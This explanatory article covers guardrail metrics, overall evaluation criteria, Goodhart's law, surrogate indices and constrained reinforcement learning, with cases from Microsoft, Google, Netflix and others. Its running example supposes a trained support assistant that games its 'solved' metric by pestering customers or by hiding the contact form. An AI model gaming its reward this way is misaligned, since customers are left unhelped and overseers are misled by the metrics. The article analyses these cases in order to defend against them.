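# Guardrail metrics, overall evaluation criteria and constrained reinforcement learning

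## What guardrails and limits are for

A guardrail metric is a measurement that a company watches while it tries to improve something else. The company picks one main number to raise and decides beforehand how much worse certain other numbers may get. In constrained reinforcement learning, engineers express the same goal mathematically and train software by trial and error to raise one quantity while keeping others within limits. Both practices exist because the number an organisation can raise is rarely an exact measure of what it wants.

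Suppose a company uses an automated assistant to answer customers' questions, and judges it by the share of conversations that customers mark "solved". The monthly chart could show the same rise in that share whether the assistant solved more problems or asked "Did that help?" after every message until customers clicked yes to stop being asked.

Some companies already set prices using numbers of this kind. Intercom charges 99 cents each time its support assistant, Fin, achieves a "resolution", meaning that the customer either confirmed the answer or left without asking for more help. A customer who leaves in frustration therefore counts as a resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. In March 2026, VentureBeat reported that Intercom had also built reinforcement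 learning systems around real resolution outcomes, when Fin was resolving two million queries a week. The incentive in the example is therefore an ordinary commercial one, although none of this is evidence that Fin pesters anybody.

### Proxies, gaming and Goodhart's law

The assistant's designers have a true objective: customers whose problems are solved and who stay with the company because of it. Nobody can measure this from the log when a chat ends, because some of it shows only months later and some never shows. So the company uses a proxy, a quantity it can measure, in place of the true objective. Gaming, which machine learning researchers also call reward hacking, means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the true objective. Gaming can be unintentional. For example, an engineer who keeps adjusting the assistant until the "solved" share goes up may end up with one that pesters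 people.

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England from 1968. Goodhart (1997) describes its origin in *Whither Now?*. A 1970 Bank study that he worked on found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the amount of money in the British economy and incomes and interest rates. The Bank used his work as one argument for dropping its direct controls on lending in 1971, because if the relationship held, interest rates alone could steer the money supply. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they offered such high rates on large ones that some borrowers could arguably make a profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. Broad money grew far faster than incomes could explain.

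Critics blamed loose monetary policy, and Goodhart attributes a large part of the breakdown, but not all of it, to the change of regime. He was intrigued that these relationships became unreliable in most of the developed world between 1972 and 1974, and that the one that broke down worst was almost always the one for the indicator the central bank had chosen. In a joking footnote based on this pattern, for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, he wrote that a statistical regularity collapses once a government relies on it for control. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities.

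That wording overstates what Goodhart observed, which was a tendency in a few countries over three turbulent years. In Britain, the relationship for narrow money, which the Bank did not use as its main gauge, stayed stable throughout. Pressure on a measure tends to damage it, but how much has to be determined case by case.

### Testing a change and training a system

Companies optimise a proxy whenever they use it to choose between versions of a product, and the standard way to choose is a randomised A/B test. The company randomly assigns some users to keep the existing product (the control) and the rest to get the changed one (the treatment) over the same days, and analysts compare the two groups' averages. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), an account of testing at Microsoft, explains that the season and competitors' moves affect both groups alike because users are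 assigned at random. A difference too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the change to the product.

Without the random split, the same figures can mislead badly. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives the example of Office 365, where users who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. This is because heavy users run into more errors and also tend to stay, not because errors make people loyal.

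A company judges the tested change by a single measure, its overall evaluation criterion (OEC). The OEC must respond within the week or two that a test lasts and, as far as anyone can tell, drive the company's long-term goals. A guardrail metric is a measure that the change is not meant to improve but must not worsen by more than a stated amount. Page load time is a common example. Almost any new feature slows a page down a little, and Dmitriev and colleagues note that Microsoft's teams expect small slowdowns and generally do not allow large ones.

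An A/B test compares versions that people have already written, whereas reinforcement learning produces the version itself. It trains a policy, which is the rule, often a neural network, by which a system chooses its actions. The support assistant's policy turns the conversation so far into the next message. Training tries to maximize a number called the reward, which might be 1 if the customer marks the conversation "solved" and 0 otherwise. It runs the policy through many conversations and keeps adjusting it so that the kinds of message that led to higher reward become more likely. If pestering customers gets conversations marked "solved" more often than explaining does, the policy shifts towards pestering, even if nobody had thought of that approach.

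### A weight inside the score, or a limit outside it

Pestered customers still have their problem, so many of them will write in again. The company could start counting the share who do so within a week. It then has to decide what to do with the new number. It can put a weight on it inside the score, by subtracting some multiple of it from the "solved" share. Or it can leave the score alone and set a limit outside it, turning down any version in which more than, say, 11% of customers write again. With invented figures, in which each score is the "solved" share minus the weight times the share who write again, the choice looks like this:

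| Version | Marked "solved" | Write again within a week | Score, weight 1 | Score, weight 3 | Within 11% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current assistant | 60% | 10% | 50 | 30 | yes |
| Clearer answers | 63% | 10.5% | 52.5 | 31.5 | yes |
| Larger "solved" button | 70% | 14% | 56 | 28 | no |
| Prompt after every message | 82% | 15% | 67 | 37 | no |

Without the last row, the larger button wins at a weight of 1 and the clearer answers win at a weight of 3. The clearer answers also win under the limit, so a well-chosen weight and a limit can lead to the same decision. With the last row included, prompting after every message raises the "solved" share so much that it wins even at a weight of 3, while the limit still rules it out. The company could raise the weight to 5, which would put the clearer answers ahead (10.5 points against 7 for the prompts), but a version with an even bigger gain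 in the "solved" share could still beat them.

When a bad quantity is given a weight, a large enough gain in the main quantity will always make up for more of it. No gain can make up for exceeding a limit, but a limit ignores differences among versions that meet it. If repeat contacts must stay under 11%, the company treats a rate of 10% the same as a rate of 10.9%.

A very high weight and a guardrail can look interchangeable in extreme cases. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, who ran experiments at Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn, imagine in *Introduction and Motivation* (2020), the opening chapter of their textbook, a company testing the food and lighting on a sinking cruise ship. Passenger safety should matter too much there to trade any of it away, and they treat a very high weight on safety and a safety guardrail as equivalent ways to ensure this. The two are nearly equivalent for blocking harmful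 changes, but with an enormous weight, even a tiny difference in safety would decide the choice between two menus, whereas a guardrail would let the company choose on the food if neither menu affected safety.

Most companies mix the methods. An OEC is often a weighted sum. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, weighs revenue against measures of user experience such as how often people come back, and its guardrails act as limits around that sum. In reinforcement learning, the version with limits is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a model of sequential choice in which a policy maximises expected reward while keeping expected costs within limits. A "cost" is any secondary quantity the designers want to restrict, whether or not it is money. "Expected" means that the limit applies to the average, so a single conversation may exceed it. A common training method turns each limit back into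 a weight and adjusts that weight until the policy meets the limit.

### Where the practice came from

The idea dates back to at least the 1980s, when Andrew Grove of Intel advised managers in *High Output Management* to pair each measure of an intended effect with a measure of its side effect. A manager who watches inventory levels should also watch shortages, because the easiest way to reduce inventory is to let items run out. Software firms still report paired measures. Fin's product page, for example, reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions for its newer model alongside 16.5% fewer hallucinations, or made-up answers.

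Medicine contributed the randomised trial and the habit of recording harms separately from benefits. A trial of a blood pressure drug has a main endpoint, the fall in blood pressure, and safety endpoints such as liver damage, which can rule the drug out however well it works. Slides from Microsoft (2007) recommended controlled experiments to web companies partly because such experiments were the standard in US drug testing. By then online testing was a few years old. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe a test at Amazon, which had a credit card offer on its home page in 2004. Moving the offer to the shopping cart added tens of millions of dollars to annual profit. *Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Kohavi, Longbotham and colleagues, 2009) was the field's early practical guide. Large internet companies now run thousands or tens of thousands of experiments a year.

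Constrained decision processes developed separately, in operations research and engineering. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) looked for the policy with the highest long-run reward subject to limits on several long-run costs. Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) brought together the theory of a single controller with several objectives, which minimises one cost while keeping the others within bounds. His typical objectives were delay, loss and throughput in communication networks. In such problems, the costs are what the engineers care about, and no choice of route can make a lost call look like a completed one. A support assistant's costs, like its reward, are only proxies.

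### Accidental harm and gaming

Guardrails can catch harm that a change causes by accident. Bing tested extra links inside its advertisements that took users straight to the relevant part of an advertiser's site. Kohavi and Longbotham report that the OEC was to raise revenue per user without degrading the main engagement measures. Revenue rose, but the engagement measures fell and pages loaded more slowly, probably because the links took up more vertical space. Bing would have launched this version if it had considered only revenue. Instead, the team made room for the links by showing fewer ads per search. The feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, with no net effect on users.

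Accidents like this are common because people are poor at predicting what a change will do. Only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. Dmitriev and colleagues suspect that the most frequent cause of a misleading result is a bug introduced while building the feature. A guardrail works well against such errors. Nobody picked the ad links for their effect on page load time, so Bing could use load time as independent evidence about them.

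The other job is to restrain a system that is searching for ways to raise the score. In the support assistant example, training could find a fifth version that makes the contact form hard to find once a customer has clicked "solved". If 85% of conversations then end "solved" and only 9% of customers write again, this version is within the limit and, at a weight of 3, scores 58, far above everything in the table. Customers are worse off, but the share who write again, which was supposed to reveal the problem, has improved because customers who cannot find the form do not write again. The second measure is no longer independent evidence, because the search acts on it as well as on the first, and good service is only one of the ways to keep it low.

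The two jobs overlap in practice. Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, and a company that keeps whatever raises its OEC is slowly searching for ways to raise it, with people in the loop. Kohavi, Tang and Xu mention click-through rate, the share of page views that lead to a click, as a measure that proved too easy to game and had to change. Zendesk, another seller of support assistants, has a language model read each conversation and judge whether the assistant dealt with the request before it counts as an automated resolution for billing. This check should catch many honest miscounts, but it is less clear that it would hold up against an assistant trained over millions of conversations to pass it.

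Experience with A/B tests gives good reason to use guardrails against accidents. It is an open question whether limits on secondary signals can also stop a system from gaming a main measure it can manipulate. The answer depends largely on how easily the system can manipulate the secondary signals too.

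## Choosing a main metric that predicts long-term results

A better main metric leaves less for guardrails to catch. An OEC must respond within a test and drive long-term goals. *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) adds that it must be sensitive enough that an improvement of realistic size moves it by more than chance would, and timely enough to inform the decision. It should also be hard to game.

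These demands conflict. For the support assistant, contract renewals come close to the true objective and are hard to fake, but few contracts come up for renewal during a two-week test. Clicks on "solved" number in the thousands, but they respond to almost any change, including pestering customers to click. Google found the same conflict in a large recommendation system. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) compared how well 70 candidate metrics tracked the long-term "north star" across more than 300 past tests. "North star" is the industry's term for the measure of success a company ultimately cares about. The more often a metric showed a clear change, the worse it tended to track the north star. The north star's own short-term value tracked it best but was the least sensitive.

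### Adding the parts together

When the OEC is a weighted sum, its components come in different units, so analysts first put them on a common scale. Zito and colleagues use the percentage difference between treatment and control, reverse the sign of anything that should go down, and choose weights that add up to 1:

change in OEC = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here each x is the percentage change in one component and each w is its weight. Applied to the invented support assistant figures, with 0.7 on the "solved" share and 0.3 on customers who write again, the sum gives:

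| Version | Change in "solved" share | Change in repeat contacts | Change in OEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer answers | +5% | +5% | +2.0 |
| Larger "solved" button | +16.7% | +40% | −0.3 |
| Prompt after every message | +36.7% | +50% | +10.7 |

The choice of scale also affects how much weight each metric gets. Repeat contacts start at only 10%, so one extra percentage point is a 10% rise, while one point on a "solved" share of 60% is a rise of less than 2%. With weights of 0.7 on the "solved" share and 0.3 on repeat contacts, a one-point rise in repeat contacts therefore cancels out a rise of about 2.6 points in the "solved" share. A team that thought it was favouring the "solved" share would be giving more weight to each point of repeat contacts, and the prompts would still win.

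A component of the main metric that is a ratio can fall even when a change is a success, so Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always reporting the numerator and denominator next to it. They give the example of a team that moved a block of links higher up on Microsoft's MSN home page and saw the block's click-through rate fall by 40%. Clicks on the block had risen by 74%, but the number of times users saw it had risen by 200%. The change was a success, and revenue went up.

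### Amazon's emails and Bing's bug

Amazon once judged its automated marketing emails by the revenue from people who clicked through them. The flaw, as Kohavi and colleagues describe it, is that sending more email nearly always brings in more revenue, so the score rewarded volume, and customers complained. Amazon first limited how often it could email any one person, but then had to decide which of several campaigns got the next slot. It later put the harm into the score. Someone who unsubscribes can no longer receive offers, and Amazon estimated what that costs over the customer's lifetime:

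OEC = (revenue from the email − unsubscriptions × lifetime loss per unsubscription) ÷ recipients

Suppose an email campaign goes to 100,000 people, brings in $4,000 and causes 1,500 of them to unsubscribe. It earns 4 cents in revenue per recipient. But if each unsubscription costs $3, the total cost is $4,500 and the campaign's score is minus half a cent per recipient. When Amazon charged campaigns only a few dollars per unsubscription, more than half had negative scores. This result led Amazon to create a new unsubscribe page, which by default removed people from one family of campaigns instead of all Amazon email.

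This score has an advantage because its weight is an amount of money, which analysts can estimate and argue about with evidence. But it still only counts annoyance that makes people unsubscribe, so a campaign with a hard-to-find unsubscribe link would score better.

Bing's case is stranger. A bug in a test of its ranking system gave the treatment group very poor search results, and two of the company's main measures improved: queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who could not find what they wanted searched again, and the adverts looked better next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues deal with this by splitting the number of queries into factors:

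queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a run of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The random split fixes the number of users in a test, so the total number of queries depends on sessions per user and queries per session. More sessions per user suggests that people find the search engine worth returning to, but more queries per session often means that they are struggling. If users normally have 10 sessions with 2 queries each, they issue 20 queries. If bad results change this to 9.5 sessions with 2.3 queries each, the total rises to almost 22 even though users are starting to leave.

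In another test, Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Users at first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually came back less often. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) cite this test in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, their write-up of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities.

### Checking a candidate against past tests

Bing's own checks found sessions per user to be of little use in an ordinary test, even though it seems like the right main metric. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes a collection of past experiments that Bing uses to compare metrics. A panel of experts labelled each experiment as good or bad for users after going through it with its owner and reviewing the numbers, user studies and feedback. They did not rely on the existing metrics alone, because that would have favoured the metrics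 they hoped to replace. They also did not treat a launch as proof that a change was good, because Bing launches some features for other reasons.

An analyst tests a new metric by computing it for every experiment in the collection, which gives two main scores. Sensitivity is the share of experiments in which the metric changed significantly, or by more than chance would plausibly explain. Label agreement is the share in which it changed significantly and in the direction that matches the experts' label. If, out of 100 experiments, one metric changes significantly in 10 and matches the label in all 10, while another changes significantly in 50 and matches in 40, their label agreement scores are 0.10 and 0.40, even though the second metric was wrong 10 times. Bing mostly accepted this tradeoff because the errors usually had known causes and there were warning signs in other metrics.

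Sessions per user had the lowest label agreement of the common metrics that Dmitriev and Wu compared. This metric rarely changes, because a person's need to search is roughly constant and extra sessions mostly have to come from a rival search engine. Queries per user agreed with the labels better when analysts treated a decrease as an improvement, which is consistent with the bug. The same was true of the click rate on adverts. Among the simple metrics, the share of queries with a click on an ordinary web result agreed well with the labels. Bing's best metrics used a more elaborate, confidential definition of a successful search.

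Small changes in a metric's definition can matter a lot. Bing measured how long users took to click on their first result. When analysts counted only clicks after which the user stayed away for at least 30 seconds, sensitivity almost doubled and label agreement tripled. However, the collection of experiments is biased because the experts deliberately included ones on which existing metrics had failed. Dmitriev and Wu advise also checking any winning metric on a random sample of recent experiments.

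### Predicting an outcome that has not happened yet

Expert labels are slow to produce and are still opinions. Another approach is to use data on people's later outcomes. Cancer researchers have long used tumour size as a stand-in for survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea by combining several early outcomes into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

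The method needs older data in which both the early and the late outcomes are known. From these, analysts build a model that predicts the late outcome from a person's early outcomes S and background characteristics X. That prediction is the surrogate index:

index(S, X) = average late outcome among people with early outcomes S and characteristics X

In a new test, they calculate the index for everybody and estimate the long-term effect as the treatment average minus the control average. For the support assistant, suppose that in past years the renewal rate was 90% among customers who marked a conversation "solved" and didn't write again, 80% among those who did neither, and 60% among those who wrote again. If 55%, 35% and 10% of the control group fall into these three categories, its predicted renewal rate is 83.5%. If a new version changes those shares to 62%, 28% and 10%, the predicted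 rate is 84.2%, so the company can estimate a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year early.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the strong assumptions this method requires. Assignment in the new test must be random, or as good as random once the analyst accounts for X. The early outcomes must carry all the information about how the treatment affects the late one (surrogacy). The link between early and late outcomes must be the same in the old data as in the new test (comparability). An A/B test ensures only the first. If the new assistant got its extra "solved" marks by pestering people, the pestered customers would not renew at 90%. If the irritation lowered the renewal rate by two percentage points among all customers, the true effect would be a loss of 1.3 points, but the index would still show a gain of 0.7.

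Recording more early outcomes makes surrogacy more plausible, because less of the treatment's effect can bypass them. It does not remove hidden differences between people, like those that made error messages in Office 365 look good for loyalty. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that these differences can make estimates too high, and that a change can even raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention. Statisticians call that reversal the surrogate paradox. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives clickbait as an example. People who click more also tend to buy more, but a change that makes headlines more like clickbait can increase clicks while reducing purchases.

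Sigerson and colleagues report that in a 21-month experiment on the amount of advertising at the music service Pandora, predictions from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) compared surrogate estimates with the real long-run results of nine randomised trials in development economics and found that the estimates tended to be too low. So the error can go in either direction. For a launch decision, an error in the size of an effect matters less than an error in its sign, and two of the organisations at the 2026 workshop said that biased indices of this kind still agreed well with the launch decisions that the true outcomes would have led to.

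### When two metrics share the same noise

A company with hundreds of old tests can compare tests instead of people. It plots each test's effect on the short-term metric against its effect on the long-term metric and checks whether the points fall along a line. In principle, this deals with the clickbait problem, because the plot would show which changes raised clicks but lowered purchases.

The points on the plot are estimates, so chance can produce a misleading slope. In any one test, the treatment group may happen to get slightly more heavy users, who click more and stay longer. Both metrics then go up even if the change did nothing. In another test, the control group may get more heavy users, and both metrics go down. Across many tests, the plot slopes upwards even if no change had any effect. Sigerson and colleagues point out that analysts can see this by randomly reshuffling who counts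 as treated in old tests. Strong relationships appear among the estimated effects, although the true effects are zero by construction.

For a test with n users split evenly between two groups, the distortion has a simple form:

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + (4 ÷ n) × covariance between individual users

In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,500 tests in which the true effects on the proxy and the long-term metric had a correlation of 0.2, the noise had a correlation of 0.7, and the noise had twice the variance of the true effects. The raw correlation in such data is about (0.2 + 2 × 0.7) ÷ (1 + 2) = 0.53, so a poor proxy looks decent. Running more tests of the same size makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. Making each test ten times larger would lower it to about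 0.28.

Bibaut and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the noise. The covariance of metrics among individual users is fairly stable from one test to the next, so a company can estimate it from its whole user base, divide it by the size of the test, and subtract the result from the raw covariance. In the simulated example, noise accounts for 1.4 of the raw covariance of 1.6, leaving 0.2. It also accounts for 2 of each raw variance of 3, leaving 1, so the correlation returns to 0.2.

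Tripuraneni and colleagues estimate the same quantity with a two-layer hierarchical model. The upper layer assumes that each test's true effects come from one common bell-shaped distribution, and the lower layer adds noise of a known size to produce the measured effects. Fitting the model to the old tests finds the common distribution that best explains the data, which includes the true correlation. A third option is to split each test's users at random and measure the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other, so that the two measurements don't share noise.

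The problem occurs even at Netflix's scale. Across 96 comparisons, Bibaut and colleagues found that the line relating a short-term metric to a long-term one was about 50% steeper when they cut each test to 1 million users than when they kept 15 million. Subtracting the noise reduced the typical error by about 63%, though they measured the error against their own corrected estimate from the full tests.

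### Why the best proxy depends on the size of the test

Once the true correlation is known, sensitivity comes back into the picture. Tripuraneni and colleagues define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a new test and the true effect on the long-term metric, which works out as:

quality = true correlation ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ variance of the proxy's true effects)

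A well-aligned but noisy proxy with a true correlation of 0.9 and a noise ratio of 8 has a quality of 0.9 ÷ 3 = 0.30. A less aligned but less noisy proxy with a correlation of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.44 has a quality of 0.42, so it is the better choice. If the test has 16 times as many users, both noise ratios fall by a factor of 16 and the first proxy becomes the better choice, with a quality of 0.73 compared with 0.49 for the second.

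On 307 real tests of a Google recommendation system, a combination of metrics whose weights varied with test size had a quality of 0.302, against 0.258 for the best single metric. A correlation of 0.30 is still not high. Under the model's assumptions, and if effects centre on zero, the proxy's measured effect has the same sign as the true long-term effect in about 60% of tests, compared with 50% by chance. Many of those tests have effects so small that the sign hardly matters, and companies act mainly on significant results, so their actual decisions should be right more often than this.

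*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) applies similar reasoning to tests that measure the north star imprecisely. A Netflix programme aimed to increase plays and used clicks as the proxy. In data from 15 tests with 50 treatment arms (the versions tested against a control), about 60% of the arms had a significant effect on clicks and only 25% on plays. For tests with fewer than about 2 million users per arm, the best decision rule used only clicks. At 5 million, the usual size, it put 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays, and at 25 million it put about 90% on plays.

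### How well chosen proxies have performed

The largest published check of a surrogate index on product tests comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took 1,098 treatment arms from 200 tests of personalisation algorithms and used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its 63-day result. The predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the arms Netflix would have launched using the index, 79% were winners at 63 days (precision). These arms included 65% of all 63-day winners (recall), and none was significantly harmful at 63 days.

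The 95% agreement is less impressive than it looks because about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so a rule that always predicted "no clear effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. The index showed no clear effect for 86.5% of arms, and if both shares refer to the same arms, agreement cannot have exceeded 92.5%. The target was also an average over all 63 days, including the 14 used to predict it. Recall is more informative. The index missed a third of the winners, but Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53% more tests would make up for this (1 ÷ 0.65 is roughly 1.54), and two-week tests could allow up to four times as many.

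Google's results come from a better design because they include tests run after the team had chosen its proxy. Zito and colleagues searched for weighted sums that were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other weights would improve either sensitivity or correlation with the north star without reducing the other. They used about 300 tests, with daily active users in the last week of a 30-day test as the long-term outcome. Over the following six months, they tried the proxy on more than 500 new tests. It detected a significant effect 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star did. When the long-term north star moved significantly, the proxy detected the change in 72% of cases and the short-term north star in about 40%. The proxy never moved significantly in the wrong direction in these tests, and it did so in less than 1% of cases in the team's other analyses.

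If a company chooses among proxies by trying many decision rules on its old tests, the best rule's record will be partly due to luck. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) therefore use some of each test's users to pick the winning version and the rest to measure the gain. Applying this method to 123 Netflix tests, they estimated that a new rule would have raised the total gain in the north star by 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule.

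Most people at the 2026 workshop thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, though they acknowledged that systematic public evidence on this is scarce because long tests are expensive. They also said that an early reading of the long-term metric is often hard to beat as a predictor. They preferred simple indices because managers lose trust in a score when nobody can explain why it moved.

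### What past tests leave out

All this validation uses changes that people designed, mostly for ordinary product reasons. Few of them were the best of a huge number of attempts to raise the metric under study, and such a search favours whatever raises the metric most easily. In one workshop participant's example, a team learns from past tests that engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60, so it starts sending users a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 rises, but the past correlation is no longer a reason to expect more engagement on day 60.

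The known reversals also involve the kind of change that an optimiser for engagement would find. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking formula, including the one that demoted clickbait. After a month, the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years it was less active than other users. YouTube did roughly the opposite when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but was above the comparison group's by three months. Changes to content quality are a small share of all tests, so they barely affect an average rate of agreement, but they could be a large share of the changes an optimiser finds.

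Long-running tests are also a selected group. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large in either direction. The tests that last long enough to validate a proxy therefore mostly had modest effects. A system that pushes the proxy far beyond that range relies on a relationship between the proxy and the long-term outcome that nobody has observed there.

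Larger tests alone do not help. In Chou's simulations, using only the proxy to decide launches led to more launches of changes with no effect on the north star as tests grew, unless the proxy was perfectly aligned. A larger sample makes it easier to detect that the proxy moved, which leads the company to launch the change. Giving the north star more weight reduces the problem, but only when the north star can be measured during the test.

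Some evidence comes from policies fitted directly to a surrogate index. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) trained such a policy to choose which customers to target and later checked it against 18 months of actual revenue. Targeting by short-term revenue did not detectably outperform the existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues report that the index gave similar results to training on the long-term outcome itself, but add that the comparison had little statistical power. A targeting policy also has far fewer ways to exploit errors in the index than a chatbot that can write anything.

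Zito and colleagues at Google also found several signals that correlated with the north star but were too narrow for the final proxy, and they added these directly to their machine-learning systems. They report that this led to several launches that improved the long-term user experience. They refit the proxy every five or six months, and they recommend withholding all launches based on it from one group of users to check whether the north star really moved. This comparison matters more once a system trains on the signal, as Meta's chatbot did with "love" reactions, because the system's behaviour can then change what the signal means.

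## Choosing guardrail metrics and how far each may fall

Even a carefully validated main metric needs guardrails, because a future change might raise it in a way that past tests didn't cover. A badly chosen guardrail misses harm, and one that is too strict blocks good changes or makes tests take too long.

### Checking the experiment and protecting the product

In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), Kohavi, Tang and Xu separate trust-related guardrails, which show whether the experiment itself worked, from organisational guardrails, which protect the business. Crashes, load time, complaints, unsubscriptions and revenue are common organisational guardrails.

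As a trust-related check, the book recommends comparing the sizes of the two groups in every experiment. Suppose a company meant to split 100,000 users evenly but finds 50,500 in one group and 49,500 in the other. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 600 tests. Something has probably removed users from one group, and those who remain may no longer be comparable to the other group. Analysts call this imbalance a sample ratio mismatch.

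Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test on MSN that lengthened a slideshow on the home page from 12 to 16 slides. Engagement appeared to fall, and the treatment group had fewer users than expected. The extra slides had led some people to click so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and dropped them from the results. After the team adjusted the filter, the results showed a big increase in engagement.

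Organisational guardrails can mislead too. When another MSN test opened links in a new browser tab, the home page's average load time rose by 8.3%. Users no longer had to press the back button to return to the home page, so the average no longer included those reloads, which had been the fastest because the browser had stored parts of the page. A team that treated load time as a strict limit would have rejected the change over a slowdown that users did not experience.

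Global guardrails apply to every test, while local guardrails apply to a single feature. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, describes both at Spotify, where the testing platform automatically checks global guardrails such as app stability and core engagement. Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, imagines an online grocer adding an express checkout with a short list of items. The grocer hopes that more visits will end in a purchase, but customers might buy less each time, so the average purchase amount is a sensible local guardrail.

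Global guardrails are useful because a team may not think to check metrics that belong to other teams. PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* gives the example of an Airbnb test that hid hosts' house rules at checkout. Bookings went up, but guests' review ratings went down.

### Finding a signal for each way to fail

To choose local guardrails, a team can start by listing the ways in which the main metric could rise without any benefit to users, then look for a signal that each of them would move. It also has to check that the signal is sensitive enough. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of users needed for an 80% chance of detecting a change:

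users per group ≈ 16 × variance ÷ (size of change)²

For a share p, such as the share of customers who write again, the variance is p × (1 − p). The table applies this formula to the support assistant, using invented rates. The last column shows how many customers are needed to detect a rise of one tenth in each signal, for example from 10% to 11%.

| How the "solved" share could rise without benefit | Signal that should move | Usual rate | Customers per group |
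|---|---|---|---|
| Customers click "solved" by mistake | Writing again within a week | 10% | 14,400 |
| The assistant pesters customers until they click | Switching the assistant off | 5% | 30,400 |
| The contact form is hard to find | Phoning instead | 2% | 78,400 |
| Customers believe a wrong answer | Formal complaints | 0.5% | 318,400 |

Complaints may reveal the most serious harm, but they are so rare that the company needs 22 times as many customers to detect a rise in them as it does for repeat contacts. It could look for a more common early sign, such as customers correcting the assistant, or accept that a test will detect only a very large rise in complaints.

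The third row covers the version that reduced repeat contacts by hiding the contact form. Counting phone calls would help there because the assistant does not control the phone line. If the assistant could also hide the phone number, the company would need a signal from another source, such as a survey of randomly chosen customers.

Adding a guardrail for every worry would produce many false alarms. With 20 independent guardrails that each have a 5% chance of flagging a harmless change, about 64% of harmless changes would set off at least one. Real metrics are often correlated, so the true figure would usually be lower, but reviewers would still spend much of their time on false alarms.

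An average can also hide the harm a guardrail is meant to catch. Bing tested a new way of choosing adverts that was meant to raise revenue without showing more of them. Revenue rose by 2.3% and adverts per page fell by 0.6%, but the fall came from pages that reloaded when users pressed the back button. The number of adverts rose by 0.3% on the pages users saw first after a search. Dmitriev and colleagues report that Microsoft considered those pages important enough to conclude that the test had missed its goal.

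### Setting the margin

The non-inferiority margin is the largest fall in a guardrail metric that the experimenters agree in advance to tolerate. If the grocer sets a margin of 1% on sales, it launches the express checkout only if it has evidence that sales have not fallen by more than 1%. Schultzberg thinks the main benefit comes from choosing the number, because the team has to say how much of one metric it would give up to improve another.

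Rydberg advises choosing guardrails before the test starts, because a team that waits for the results will explain away every fall. The same applies to margins, because someone who has spent a month on a feature and sees repeat contacts rise by 0.8 points can easily decide that a one-point rise was always acceptable.

A tight margin needs more users. The same rule of thumb works here, with the margin in place of the size of the change, provided that the change has no real effect on the guardrail. Suppose 20,000 customers a week use the support assistant and 10% of them write again:

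| Margin on repeat contacts | Customers per group | Length of test | Extra repeat contacts allowed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14,400 | 1.4 weeks | 200 |
| 0.5 points | 57,600 | 5.8 weeks | 100 |
| 0.1 points | 1,440,000 | 144 weeks | 20 |

Halving the margin makes the test four times as long. With a margin of 0.1 points, the test would take almost three years, and the company would probably have replaced the assistant by then. With a margin of one point, it would take less than two weeks, but the company could end up with 200 more customers a week whose problems come back.

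A change that does a little harm needs a longer test, because it uses up some of the margin. The "clearer answers" version raised repeat contacts from 10% to 10.5%. Under a one-point margin, that left half a point to spare, so the company would need about 58,000 customers per group to show that the version was acceptable. A strict requirement for evidence can therefore block a good change with a small side effect because the test was too short.

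Large companies also have this problem. MSN considers a 0.5% change in page views per user important, but Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test that could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more. Detecting a 0.5% change would have taken about 240 times as many users. The lack of a significant fall in that test was therefore very weak evidence that the tested change was harmless.

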